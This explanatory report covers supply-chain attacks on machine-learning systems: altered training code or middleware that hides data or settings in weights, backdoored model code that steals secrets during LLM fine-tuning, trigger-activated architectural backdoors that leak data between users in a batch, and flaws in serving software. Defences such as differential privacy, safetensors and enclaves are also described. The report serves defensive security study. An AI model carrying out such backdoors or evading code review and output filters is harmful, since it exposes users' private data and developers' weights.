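Both methods work because neural networks can store much more than their task requires. Models memorise some training data even when the code is unaltered. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) reported that they memorise rare, random pieces of it long before they reach their best performance, so overtraining alone doesn't explain it. With altered code, the attacker can choose what the model memorises and knows how to retrieve it.

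### How much the weights can hold

For the first method, it is easy to work out roughly how much data would fit. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and the altered code uses one bit of each:

7,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 875,000,000 bytes, or 875 megabytes

At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 290,000 pages of text, more than 140 times what Linwei Ding is estimated to have taken from Google. A model with a trillion weights could hold 125 gigabytes, or about 60 copies of a large company's code. The weight file doesn't get bigger, because the hidden data replaces existing digits. An egress limit wouldn't help, since the developer has decided to release the file.

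In practice an attacker would get less data. Developers often round weights to save memory, and rounding destroys the last digits first. Kimi K3's compressed weights, for example, have few spare digits. An attacker can protect hidden data by spreading it over many weights, but the weights can then hold less of it.

The second method can encode far less data. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) notes that encoding a reduced-quality copy of one small image took 1,960 made-up examples. Adding more examples soon harms the model's accuracy, so the method could leak only about 25 to 50 images.

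If a company publishes its model's weights, an attacker can use either method, and anyone can download the file without knowing that it contains hidden data. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and only sells access to the model, an outsider can learn only what the model's answers reveal.

### Training images stored in the weights

In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) presented GradLock, an attack designed to survive rounding. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a convenient training toolkit. The victim uses it to train a model on private images, perhaps in a secure facility where inspectors check every file that leaves, and then shares the finished model. The inspectors would look for copied data files but probably wouldn't examine the numbers inside an approved model.

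GradLock uses a whole weight, rather than just a spare digit, to store each value in an image. Before training, the altered code copies some training images into the last part of the model. It then keeps those weights fixed while the rest of the model learns to compensate for them.

The researchers tested five kinds of image model on handwritten digits, everyday objects and celebrities' faces. In the main tests they hid 100 images in each model and recovered almost perfect copies in less than a second. Their standard setting could hold about 146 images and reduced accuracy by about 0.2 percent, while the highest could hold 246 and reduced it by about 0.9 percent.

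Accuracy fell more, by over 7 percent, when the last part of the model was deep and narrow. The researchers had made it wide in their main tests so that the images would fit. An attacker who had to use a victim's existing design might have to hide fewer images or accept a drop in accuracy that the victim could notice.

#### Training on users' own devices

An earlier study used a similar idea against federated learning, in which many users' devices train a model together. Each device trains a copy on its own data, such as photographs, and sends only the updated weights to a central server, which combines them. But the server also supplies the training code, so a dishonest operator already has a way to collect data hidden in the weights.

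In *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a few lines to the code that the server sends to users' devices. On each device, these lines trained a second, hidden model that shared some weights with the visible one and memorised the user's images. The server's operator could then extract the hidden model from the returned weights. The researchers didn't let their attacker create fake users, choose who took part or make conspicuous changes to the model.

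With 20 simulated users, the attack recovered all 512 small images it targeted in one dataset and an average of 506 out of 512 in another. The copies were almost perfect for up to 128 images but clearly worse for 512. With larger, more detailed images, the attack recovered nearly 64. The best earlier attack in the comparison recovered about 436 of 512 small images but required an unusual model structure that a user could spot. Gong and colleagues say their attack can also be adapted to systems in which the server sees only the sum of all users' updates.

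### Secrets memorised during fine-tuning

Many companies download an open model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), often on their own computers to avoid sending the data to anyone else. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, argue that this is less safe than it seems, because some models come with program code that the user must run to load them. They found such code in nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face.

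In these experiments, the victim writes the training scripts, prepares the data and keeps the machine offline. The attacker writes only the code that comes with the model. Once the victim deploys the fine-tuned model, the attacker can ask it questions like any other customer but can't see its weights.

The attacker wants short strings such as passwords, access keys, phone numbers and card numbers. A model doesn't easily memorise these, because each may appear only once and nothing in the surrounding text predicts it. The altered code searches the text passing through the model for likely secrets and trains the model further on each one. It also links each secret to a question that the attacker can work out later. A built-in check helps the attacker tell real secrets from false ones that the model produces.

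The main tests used a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion weights and three tasks: writing code, answering medical questions and summarising emails. The researchers planted about 170 to 850 invented secrets in each dataset, at the density they had measured in real emails. They recovered more than 98 percent of the secrets in every task, counting only exact matches. The models' scores on their normal tasks were 1.0 to 2.9 percent lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

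Three other models with 7 or 8 billion weights gave similar results. Recovery was always above 98 percent, and the effect on scores ranged from a gain of 1.8 percent to a loss of 6.0 percent. An earlier attack that altered the model's weights but not its code recovered none of the secrets in the main tests. The code-based attack succeeded because control over the code let the attacker search for secrets without knowing in advance what they would be.

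The attack became less reliable when there were more secrets to store. When the medical data contained secrets at nearly twice the original density, the attack recovered 67 percent of them from the 3-billion-weight model and 85 percent from an 8-billion-weight model. Larger models seem to be able to store more stolen data. That suggests the attack would work at least as well on the much larger models that leading companies train, but Li and colleagues didn't test any.

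The experiments used invented secrets because real ones have usually been removed from public datasets. In a separate test on real emails from the energy company Enron, the code found about 99 percent of the sensitive strings, but that test didn't measure whether a model could memorise them. Companies' own data may well contain such strings. The paper cites a 2026 investigation in which Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations that OpenAI had used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

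### Whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to learn whether a developer trained on it. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, for example, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that the person had cancer. The attacker needs only a yes or no for each record, so even a model's answers, which can carry only a little information, can reveal membership for the whole training set.

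Ordinary models already reveal something about which records they were trained on, because they tend to be more confident about examples they have seen. In tests by Chen and Pattabiraman, a leading method identified about 13 percent of the training records of unaltered models while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of other records. With their altered code, the figure rose to more than 99 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

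The altered code creates a made-up partner for each training record and makes the model memorise both. An attacker who has a record can recreate its partner and check whether the model has memorised it. The researchers tried this on 13 model designs and five sets of images, including images of colorectal cancer tissue. On the five main datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.77 percentage points and by at most 2.92.

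Standard privacy audits didn't reveal the leak. An auditor tests a model with the real records and doesn't know about their partners, so the altered models looked about as private as normal ones.

### Training settings leaked by middleware

The previous attacks target data, but in *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried to steal training settings, such as how much each training step adjusts the weights. Companies often keep these settings secret even when they publish a model. The settings are a small example of an algorithmic insight.

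The altered code in this case was in the middleware, the software between a training program and the chips it runs on. Middleware such as ONNX Runtime accepts extensions from outside developers, partly because each type of chip needs its own extension. For speed, these extensions often work directly on the numbers in memory. A company could therefore check every line of its training code and still run a malicious extension underneath it.

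The attacker and the extension use the same list, set in advance, of likely values for five settings. Encoding the choice from that list takes only 14 bits, less than two ordinary characters of text. The extension can hide each bit by spreading it over 1,024 of the model's weights. Alternatively, it can train the model to answer prearranged questions with ordinary words that stand for the settings.

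The researchers tested 19 combinations of model and dataset, with models of up to 7 billion weights, and repeated each test three times. They recovered the hidden settings from the weights without error. The models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, never changed by more than 0.0024. The researchers also recovered every setting from the models' answers, using nine questions. With this method, perplexity stayed within 1.1 times its normal level.

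Finding good settings for the largest of these models can take up to 20 days of computing, so stealing the settings would save time. But the paper's most striking comparison overstates the benefit. On one dataset, the model reached a perplexity of 11 with carefully chosen settings and 385 with settings picked at random from the list. Its perplexity before fine-tuning was about 25, so an engineer would have seen that the random settings had ruined the model and tried others.

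Fourteen bits is also much less than a complete training method. If each hidden bit needs 1,024 weights, the 875 megabytes in the earlier calculation shrink to about 850 kilobytes, which could still hold about 2,000 insights of ten lines each. However, the extension would first have to recognise the method, and it has access mostly to numbers passing through memory, not to source code or engineers' notes. Rahaman and colleagues didn't try to steal anything so complicated.

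The researchers ran most of their experiments in ordinary scripts, then built the attack into ONNX Runtime. The version that hides settings in weights gave the same results there as in the scripts on two small language models. This shows that the attack works in real software, but it doesn't independently confirm the figures because both sets of tests used the same trained models.

| Study | Code altered | What the attacker needs later | Models tested | Amount recovered |
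|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Training or data-preparation code | Weights or answers | Image and text classifiers | 70% of 10,000 documents from weights; 17 face images from answers |
| Gong and colleagues | Code sent to users' devices | Returned weights | One image model | Up to 512 small images per attack |
| Chen and Pattabiraman | Training code and model structure | Answers | 13 image models | Membership of over 99% of training records |
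| Kim and colleagues | Training toolkit | Weights | Five image models | 100 images in the main tests |
| Li and colleagues | Code supplied with a model | Answers | Four language models, 3 to 8 billion weights | Over 98% of planted secrets at the standard density |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Middleware | Weights or answers | Five language models, up to 7 billion weights | Five training settings |

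### Looking for the alteration

An obvious defence is to inspect the code before running it. Kim and colleagues gave 30 final-year software students a face-recognition project that contained their attack. Five students tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part with help from an AI code-review tool. Kim and colleagues also report that 93.3 percent ran the code without changing or examining it, which is inconsistent with five students trying to inspect it. The 93.3 percent appears to be the share of students who handed in the resulting model.

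The students had limited experience of deep learning and received marks for their models' performance, so the result is weak evidence about security engineers at a large AI company. It may better reflect how people use free code under time pressure. Chen and Pattabiraman cite an earlier survey in which more than 64 percent of participants admitted using outside code without reading it.

Automated review did no better against the attack on fine-tuning. Four code scanners raised no alerts, and none of 30 reviews by AI models (20 by Gemini 3 Pro and ten by GPT-5.6 Sol) recognised the code as data theft. But the researchers had asked for a general safety review and had not mentioned hidden functions. In the sample review they published, the AI rated part of the malicious code as a high risk but described the unusual changes to the training process as bad engineering. A developer who investigated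 that warning might have found the attack.

Malware scanners also missed the malicious middleware, though Rahaman and colleagues explain that the scanners had no rules for this type of attack. The October attack on LiteLLM showed that a valid signature wouldn't have helped much either.

Developers could also look for side effects such as slower training. The attack on fine-tuning made training about 14 percent slower. The basic version of the membership attack nearly doubled the training time, from 85 to 165 minutes, and a lighter version raised it to 108. A team that trains the same model repeatedly might notice such a delay, but a team using new code wouldn't know how long training should take.

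Examining the weights may detect altered models better than GradLock suggests. GradLock compared 60 normal and altered models and concluded that their weights looked much the same. On the everyday objects, however, the altered weights were only about half as spread out as the normal ones. A defender who could train a clean version for comparison would have a good chance of noticing this, but few users of outside code would go to that trouble.

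### Rounding and retraining the weights

A developer can also try to destroy hidden data without finding it. This works well against the simplest method, which stores data in the last digits of the model's weights. Setting those digits to zero in every weight erases the data and hardly affects the model. Kim et al. and Rahaman et al. both found that routine changes to the weights erased data hidden this way.

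The newer attacks are more robust. The hidden images looked unchanged after the GradLock researchers cleared the last digits of the weights, and their main features were still visible after the weights were rounded to 8 bits. The images lost some colour when 30 percent of the weights were removed, and 20 further rounds of training added noise, but the people in them were still recognisable. The paper shows these results only as pictures, without measurements. The retraining also wasn't a severe test, because it made only very small adjustments.

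The training settings hidden by the middleware survived up to 200 further rounds of training and the removal of half the weights without an error. The version that relied on the model's answers was less durable. It stayed intact through five rounds of clean training but began to degrade after ten. Retraining a model with the same altered middleware won't get rid of the hidden data, because the middleware can put it back.

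Rearranging the weights might be more effective. A developer can reorder the units inside a neural network without changing its answers, as long as the connections move with them. An attacker who expects an image in a particular place would then look in the wrong one. The GradLock paper suggests this defence but doesn't test it.

When stolen data leaks through a model's answers, the developer can monitor those answers. A safety filter stopped 77 percent of the leaked secrets in plain form but only 6 percent after the attackers disguised them. Limiting the number of questions could help more. The researchers calculated that collecting about 850 secrets takes nearly 900 questions with a similar structure, which a company could notice if it was looking for them.

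### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that any single training record has only a limited influence on the finished model. Developers usually achieve it by capping how much each record can change the weights at every training step and then adding random noise. This makes it hard for a model to memorise one unusual record.

The method stopped the attack on fine-tuning completely. It also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks where the model needed to learn something new, a loss large enough that many companies would decide the training was no longer worth doing. In the membership experiments, a strict cap with no added noise cut the attacker's success to below 5 percent but reduced accuracy by 14 percent. Adding noise gave more protection but reduced accuracy further.

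The noise affects only the changes that training makes to the weights. If altered code copies private data into the weights before training starts or after it ends, noise added during training may not protect that data at all.

### When altered code is meant to enforce the guarantee

A proof of differential privacy covers a model only if the program that trained it caps each record's influence and adds the right amount of noise. A program can skip those steps and still report that it carried them out. If the privacy protection comes in the same package as the attack, the user is relying on the attacker to implement it correctly.

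The two papers that tested this defence disagree about whether an attacker could get around it, because their attackers control different things. Chen and Pattabiraman say their attack can't get around it. Their attacker changes the model's structure and the way the program calculates its errors, but code the attacker doesn't control then applies the cap and noise. Li and colleagues say altered code could detect the protection and switch it off during training, although they don't report trying this. Their attacker's code runs in the same program as the protection and may be able to change it.

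Federated learning has the same problem. A user's device can add noise to its update before sending it, which should protect the user even from a dishonest server. But if the server supplies the program that adds the noise, the user still has to trust the server.

Chen and Pattabiraman tested a similar failure with SELENA, a defence that trains a model to treat its training records as if it had never seen them. They built SELENA into their altered code alongside the attack. In a standard audit, the share of training records that the auditor could identify fell from 12.5 to 1.7 percent, so the model looked unusually private, but the attacker could still identify 99.7 percent of them. A user who switched on the privacy option would have wrongly believed that it made the records safer.

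Attestation alone wouldn't solve this, because it can prove which program a machine ran but not whether that program contains the attack.

The protection has to be somewhere the altered code can't reach. The simplest protection is to remove passwords, keys and other secrets from the data before any outside code handles it. A developer can't do the same with the rest of the training data, because the model has to learn from it. For middleware, Rahaman and colleagues suggest repeating a sample of training steps on a separate, trusted system and comparing the results. But different chips normally produce slightly different numbers, so the comparison has to allow for small differences, and an attacker could hide data within them.

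## Tests of altered or vulnerable serving code

An attacker who alters training code has to hide stolen data in the weights and wait for someone to release the model. Code on a serving machine can expose the weights more directly, because they are already there in a usable form.

A serving program uses the weights to compute each answer, so it needs their actual values. Encrypting the stored weight file protects it if someone steals the disk, but the program has to decrypt the file before using it, and the decrypted weights stay in memory while the program runs. Malicious code inside the program can read that memory. Code running beside it with the same permissions usually can too, or it can request the decryption key as the program does. Sun and colleagues relied on this exposure when they recovered encrypted models from phones.

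Training machines also hold weights in memory, but outsiders can't normally send them requests. A popular service keeps copies of its weights on many machines and constantly answers requests from the public. An intruder on one of these machines may still find only part of a very large model, since developers can split it across several. The intruder also has to get terabytes past any limit on outgoing data, and some developers use protected hardware to stop other programs from reading the memory.

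### Model files that run code

An attacker can sometimes get code onto a serving machine by supplying a model for it to load. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding a program's data. Those instructions can call other functions, so opening a pickle file can run code that its author put there.

Some model repositories also include ordinary Python programs, like the one in Li and colleagues' attack on fine-tuning. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, runs these programs only if its trust_remote_code setting is on. The setting is off by default, and many companies forbid staff to turn it on.

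Criminals have already used model repositories to spread malware. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a Hugging Face repository that was downloaded about 244,000 times in under 18 hours in 2026. It contained a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. Victims had to start the program themselves, so there were probably far fewer infected computers than downloads.

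### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that people could share weights without this risk. A safetensors file has a text header that describes the blocks of numbers that follow it. The file has no place for instructions, so loading it can't run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. The format also caps the header at 100 megabytes to stop a malformed file from using up the computer's memory.

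Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI had safetensors audited before making it their default. They interpreted the results favourably in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The audit report, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), also lists problems, including a way to run code through the tool that converted old PyTorch files. Such a converter has to open the old file first, so the person running it takes the risk that the new format removes. Safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced.

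Safetensors protects the person who loads a model but not the company that owns it. Anyone with a copy of the file can read the weights, which can still contain data that altered training code hid in them. The format also doesn't cover the other files in a model's repository or mistakes in the software that reads them.

A flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers, let attackers obtain data from a server's memory without running any code on the server. Ollama uses another format for weights, called GGUF. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that a GGUF file could declare more numbers than it contained. Ollama didn't check the declared amount, so it read into neighbouring memory and copied what it found into a new file that the attacker could obtain.

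Cyera's list of exposed material includes users' messages, system prompts and API keys, but not weights. Stolen weights would often be worth little, because many people use Ollama to run models that anyone can download. Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers on the public internet, and Ollama doesn't require a password by default. The count doesn't measure how many servers had data stolen. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected.

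### Wiz's tests on shared hosting services

A hosting service runs models for many customers on shared machines, so it has to accept untrusted code and keep that code away from everyone else's data. In 2024 Wiz published tests of two such services.

Wiz researchers uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2, a public model, to Hugging Face as a private model in pickle format. Hugging Face scanned pickle files for malicious content but still ran those it flagged because so many people used the format. When the researchers sent their model a question, their code ran on Hugging Face's servers. A common default setting then let them obtain the underlying machine's identity and read cluster secrets.

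Wiz showed that someone could use those secrets to move further through the cluster. It said it "could" have reached other customers' models but didn't report opening any. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problems and later adopted Wiz's security products, so Wiz gained commercially from the work.

Wiz also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting AI applications. Running applications were well isolated, but code that ran while Hugging Face was building an application could reach an internal store of program images. The store also held other customers' images, and Wiz found that it could have copied or overwritten all of them. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal stores. The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 took a similar route, so the earlier fixes had not closed such routes everywhere.

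The second service was Replicate, where customers can upload a model packaged with the program that runs it. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the team's package ran next to a trusted program that passed requests to the model. The two shared a network connection, and the trusted program had already logged in to a queue of requests from many customers. Wiz had no password for the queue, but it could insert its own commands into the open connection. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the queue could not distinguish Wiz's commands from the trusted program's.

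Wiz redirected one request, received its input and output, and showed that it could change the answer. The researchers planned to use a request from another of their own accounts, and they say no customer data was compromised. They also say an attacker could have queried customers' private models. This would have revealed the models' answers, which is much less than a copy of their weights.

In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, Replicate engineers nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke write that they had known the internal traffic needed encryption but had thought network isolation gave them time. They had missed that the model and the trusted program shared a network. On February 2, 2024, just over two weeks after Wiz's first report, they removed the network permissions that the attack needed. By February 20 they had also encrypted the traffic. They found no evidence that anyone else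 had exploited the flaw.

Wiz later got into Replicate again by a different route. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025), a conference talk, presented a flaw that let a program escape its container, the software barrier between it and the rest of the machine. At Replicate, the flaw gave the researchers access to the host machine's files, and they found the request queue again. The earlier fix had worked against the first flaw, but the service still relied on a software barrier to keep strangers' code away from other customers' data.

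### A private name in NVIDIA's Triton server

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how Wiz attacked Triton, NVIDIA's open-source program for serving models, without supplying a model. The attack began with an error message that revealed the name of a private area of memory. Triton also let users name a memory area of their own for faster transfers, but it didn't check that the area was theirs. Someone who knew the private area's name could therefore read and change that memory.

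Triton in effect treated the name as a credential. Keeping the name secret would have hidden the mistake for longer, but NVIDIA still needed to add the missing check.

Wiz describes reaching memory that held internal data and control structures, not weights. It says an attacker could use that access to take full control of the server and steal its models, and it outlines possible methods but withholds the details. Full control would probably be enough to read the weights, for the reasons already given, but Wiz doesn't report copying a model. It told NVIDIA about the flaws in May 2025, and NVIDIA published fixes on August 4.

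### Flaws disclosed in 2026

Several of the newest flaws undermined the setting that is supposed to stop a model's own code from running. Pluto Security found that a single entry in a model's configuration file could make Transformers download and run a program from elsewhere, even with trust_remote_code off and a safe weight file. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that no warning appeared. Pluto demonstrated the attack with its own malicious model and didn't report any real victims.

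Pluto counted 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in about six months, but the attack also required an optional package called kernels. That package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, so the 232 million figure greatly overstates how many installations were at risk. Pluto argues that the machines with kernels are often the most valuable ones, because the package speeds up work on graphics chips. Hugging Face released the fix in March, three months before the public announcement. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly downloads.

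GCVE (2026) recorded a separate flaw in Transformers that let the configuration of one type of model override the user's refusal. The serving program vLLM had similar problems. Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* describes code from a model repository running as the server started. After two rounds of repairs, OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) reported that the code for two model designs still allowed outside programs even if the user had refused them, so the setting did not protect users in every part of the program.

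Other flaws were in components that support serving. LMCache saves a model's intermediate work so the server doesn't have to repeat it. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), its separate cache server opened some messages with pickle without requiring the sender to log in. By default, only programs on the same machine could send such messages. But LMCache's example setup for Kubernetes accepted them from every connected network, so an administrator who copied it could have exposed the server. The security company JFrog, which found the flaw, gave operators no way to tell whether anyone had already exploited it.

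Code running on a cache server may have easier access to users' data than to the model's weights, which a different program holds. A GitHub user has alleged in separate reports that LMCache lets outsiders read data cached for different customers, but the project had not confirmed this by October 7.

The llama.cpp flaw published on November 26 may bring an attacker closer to a model. According to Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026), it affects an optional component that spreads a model's work over several machines. Each machine presumably holds some of the weights. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no known attacks and no public exploit code.

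| Software | What an attack requires | What an attacker could get | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (configuration flaw) | The kernels package, and a user who loads a malicious model | Code running with that user's permissions | Version 5.3.0 |
| vLLM (two model designs) | A user who loads a malicious model | Code running on the server | Version 0.18.0 |
| Ollama | A server the attacker can reach | Contents of memory, such as prompts and keys | Version 0.17.1 |
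| LMCache | A cache server the attacker can reach | Code running on the cache server | None by October 7 |
| llama.cpp | The optional component, on a machine the attacker can reach | A crash, or code running on that machine | Build b12658 |

All five programs are open source. Pluto found its flaw by following data from a downloaded file through the published code, which supports Booth and colleagues' view that reading code helps people find vulnerabilities. But a company that builds on this software can't hide the flaws by keeping its own code private. It isn't clear how much the flaws matter to the largest AI developers, which may use other serving software or block outside access to these components. None of the reports describes the theft of a secret model.

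### One user's data in another user's answer

Serving programs often process several users' requests together in a batch to use expensive chips more efficiently. The model is supposed to keep the requests separate. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that someone who alters a model's architecture can break that separation. The attack targets user data and does not extract the model's weights.

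The attacker adds a few operations to the model's computation graph, which specifies how its numbers are combined. These operations do nothing until a request begins with a secret trigger phrase, then copy data between different users' positions in the batch. The serving program can be completely sound, so a reviewer who checked only that program would miss the change.

The attacker needs to change the architecture, not just read it, before a company deploys the model, and later needs to have a request processed in the same batch as a victim's. The attacker can't choose who else is in the batch, so it's hard to spy on a particular person, but the attacker can still spy on whoever is there.

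Küchler and colleagues describe three versions of the attack. One gives the attacker a copy of the victim's answer, and another replaces the victim's answer with text the attacker controls. They didn't measure these two, because the added operations copy the data directly and so work whenever the trigger does. Neither version recovers the victim's question, since the model has already processed it by the time the copying starts.

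The third version changes the model's internal calculations to steer what it writes, for example by making it repeat the question before answering. The researchers tested this on three models with 2 to 8 billion weights, using 100 text samples. When they inserted the change at the best position, the models repeated the text in 88, 100 and 99 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for the unaltered models. A poor position could reduce the rate to 7 percent in one model, but an attacker could try each position in advance and keep the best. The researchers also made all three models refuse nearly every request. They ran these tests on their own copies of public models, not on a live service.

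The proposed defence is a program that checks the architecture before anyone uses the model. It numbers the users in a batch and tracks which of them could have influenced each value. To save memory, it records only the lowest and highest user numbers for each value. A value that depends only on user 3 has the record (3, 3). If the model combines it with a value from user 5, the result has the record (3, 5), which shows that data from more than one user has mixed. No later step can turn a mixed record back into a single-user one, so an attacker can't hide the mixing by adding more operations. If every value in each user's answer carries only that user's number, the checker has proved that the architecture keeps users' data separate.

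Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 public model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. It did neither for the other 1,050, in many cases probably because it didn't support one of their operations or couldn't fix the sizes of their data in advance. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check.

The 269 leaks were accidents, not planted attacks. The affected models compressed numbers based on the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's input can slightly affect how the model rounds another's. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit.

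A proof of safety applies only to the input size that the checker examined, so a company would have to check every version it runs. The checker also can't yet handle models whose sequence of operations is decided while they run, and it doesn't check for leaks through timing. Küchler and colleagues expect code review at leading AI companies to discourage employees from planting such a change. They are more worried about outsiders who convert popular models to other formats and re-upload them, because a company that downloads a copy may never compare the copy's architecture with the original's.

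## Systems that publish their code and keep their assets secret

Companies that run AI services rarely let outsiders inspect their server software. Apple does for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. By that standard, PCC should be able to keep its users' data secret while attackers study its code.

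Apple publishes the compiled programs that run Private Cloud Compute (PCC), but the source code of only some parts. Compiled programs are hard for people to read, but attackers can still reverse-engineer them, so Apple has to design PCC for attackers who know how it works.

### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

A server can't answer a question without decrypting it. An ordinary service can promise not to keep the question, but outsiders can't check the promise. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which the user's own device checks the server before sending anything:

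1. Apple records each software release in a public log as a set of measurements, which are short fingerprints of the code. It can add entries to the log but can't remove one without others being able to notice.
2. When a server starts, its security chip loads only code that Apple has signed. Nobody can add more code while the server is running.
3. The server sends the device an attestation, which lists the fingerprints of the software it is running.
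4. The device compares the fingerprints with the log. If they match a listed release, it encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The server answers the request and deletes it.

If an intruder changes the program to save every question, the changed program will have a different fingerprint. If the intruder leaves it out of the log, users' devices will not communicate with the server. If the intruder gets Apple to sign and log it, the devices will accept it, but the log will permanently show that Apple's servers were allowed to run that release.

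Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if relevant software updates come out. Devices can therefore send data to a release before any outsider has had a chance to examine it, so publication may come too late to help the first victims of a bad release.

Apple also removed the tools that administrators use to log in to a server and inspect it. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might still break into one server, so it tries to stop that attacker from targeting a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers. An attacker who controls one server would see a small share of the requests and could not steer a particular person's requests to it.

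### What users still have to trust

Apple gives researchers tools for running PCC's software on a Mac. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers can check that the log is consistent and modify the software to study it. Techstrong IT reported that they can also run it with demonstration models, so they can test the code without having the models Apple uses for its customers.

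But users still have to trust Apple. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what an attestation can prove to users. Apple makes the chips, certifies them and writes the phone software that checks the certificates. In principle, it could certify a server that misreported what software it was running.

Apple has an outside observer monitor the checks on new servers, and it commissioned an independent audit of the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers for use. Users still depend on Apple, but they no longer have to trust every administrator who works on the service.

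In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some PCC requests would run on Google's servers, with Nvidia's graphics chips. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor should not be enough to forge it. Apple still has to approve all the software.

The Google version is new, and Apple planned to add its protections gradually over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the Google version was still a preview and that Apple was keeping its own PCC servers.

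The guarantees of Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) mainly protect users. Its five core requirements cover how the servers handle personal data, who can access it and how outsiders can verify this. Apple also protects "model assets" against tampering, but that doesn't keep the weights secret.

### The same design applied to weights

A developer can use much of this design to protect weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains how to do this with confidential computing. This technology creates an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's own operating system can't read. Decrypted weights are therefore much less exposed in an enclave than in a serving machine's ordinary memory.

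For weights, a key server does the job that the user's device does in PCC. The developer stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on this server. When an enclave starts, it sends the key server an attestation that includes a new public key. The key server checks that the enclave is running an approved program, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Only the enclave can decrypt this reply, and it then uses the key to decrypt the weights.

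An attacker who controlled the rest of the machine could copy the encrypted weights and read the enclave's program but would not have the key to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the program's contents are "normally not confidential to any party". They warn developers not to put secrets in the program, because people could find them by taking it apart.

Keeping this program secret could make the system harder to trust. The developer wants to know that the program doesn't leak weights, while the cloud company and the users want to know that it doesn't leak their data. They all need to see the source code to check.

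They also need to know that the running program came from that source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that produces exactly the same program every time, so each party can build its own copy and compare. Such a comparison would have exposed the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, which contained code that was not in the public source.

The enclave has to cover every chip that handles the weights. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that a program on the main processor handles users' text and the weights before the graphics chip does. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI company, adds that both also pass through the graphics chip's memory, so protecting only the main processor isn't enough. Cohere already sells a service that runs models in this kind of enclave.

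Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a version for the company's own models. A small program called a loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips. Most of the serving code runs outside the loader and can send it requests but can't access the decrypted weights. Anthropic's engineers could therefore change this code often, and keep it private if they wanted, without weakening the protection.

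Anthropic described this as early research and didn't promise to deploy it. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public safety roadmap that it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Those environments may or may not use the same loader.

Even a perfect enclave protects only the copy of the weights inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup could defeat the whole system. Unless the developer also trains the model in an enclave, an unencrypted copy will exist when training ends, and the developer has to guard or destroy it.

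### Approvals, signed code and separate keys

An attacker who can read or change a developer's code still has to get a program running with permission to use the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls to protect weights, including several that deal with this step. It called the package ASL-3 and meant it to guard against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

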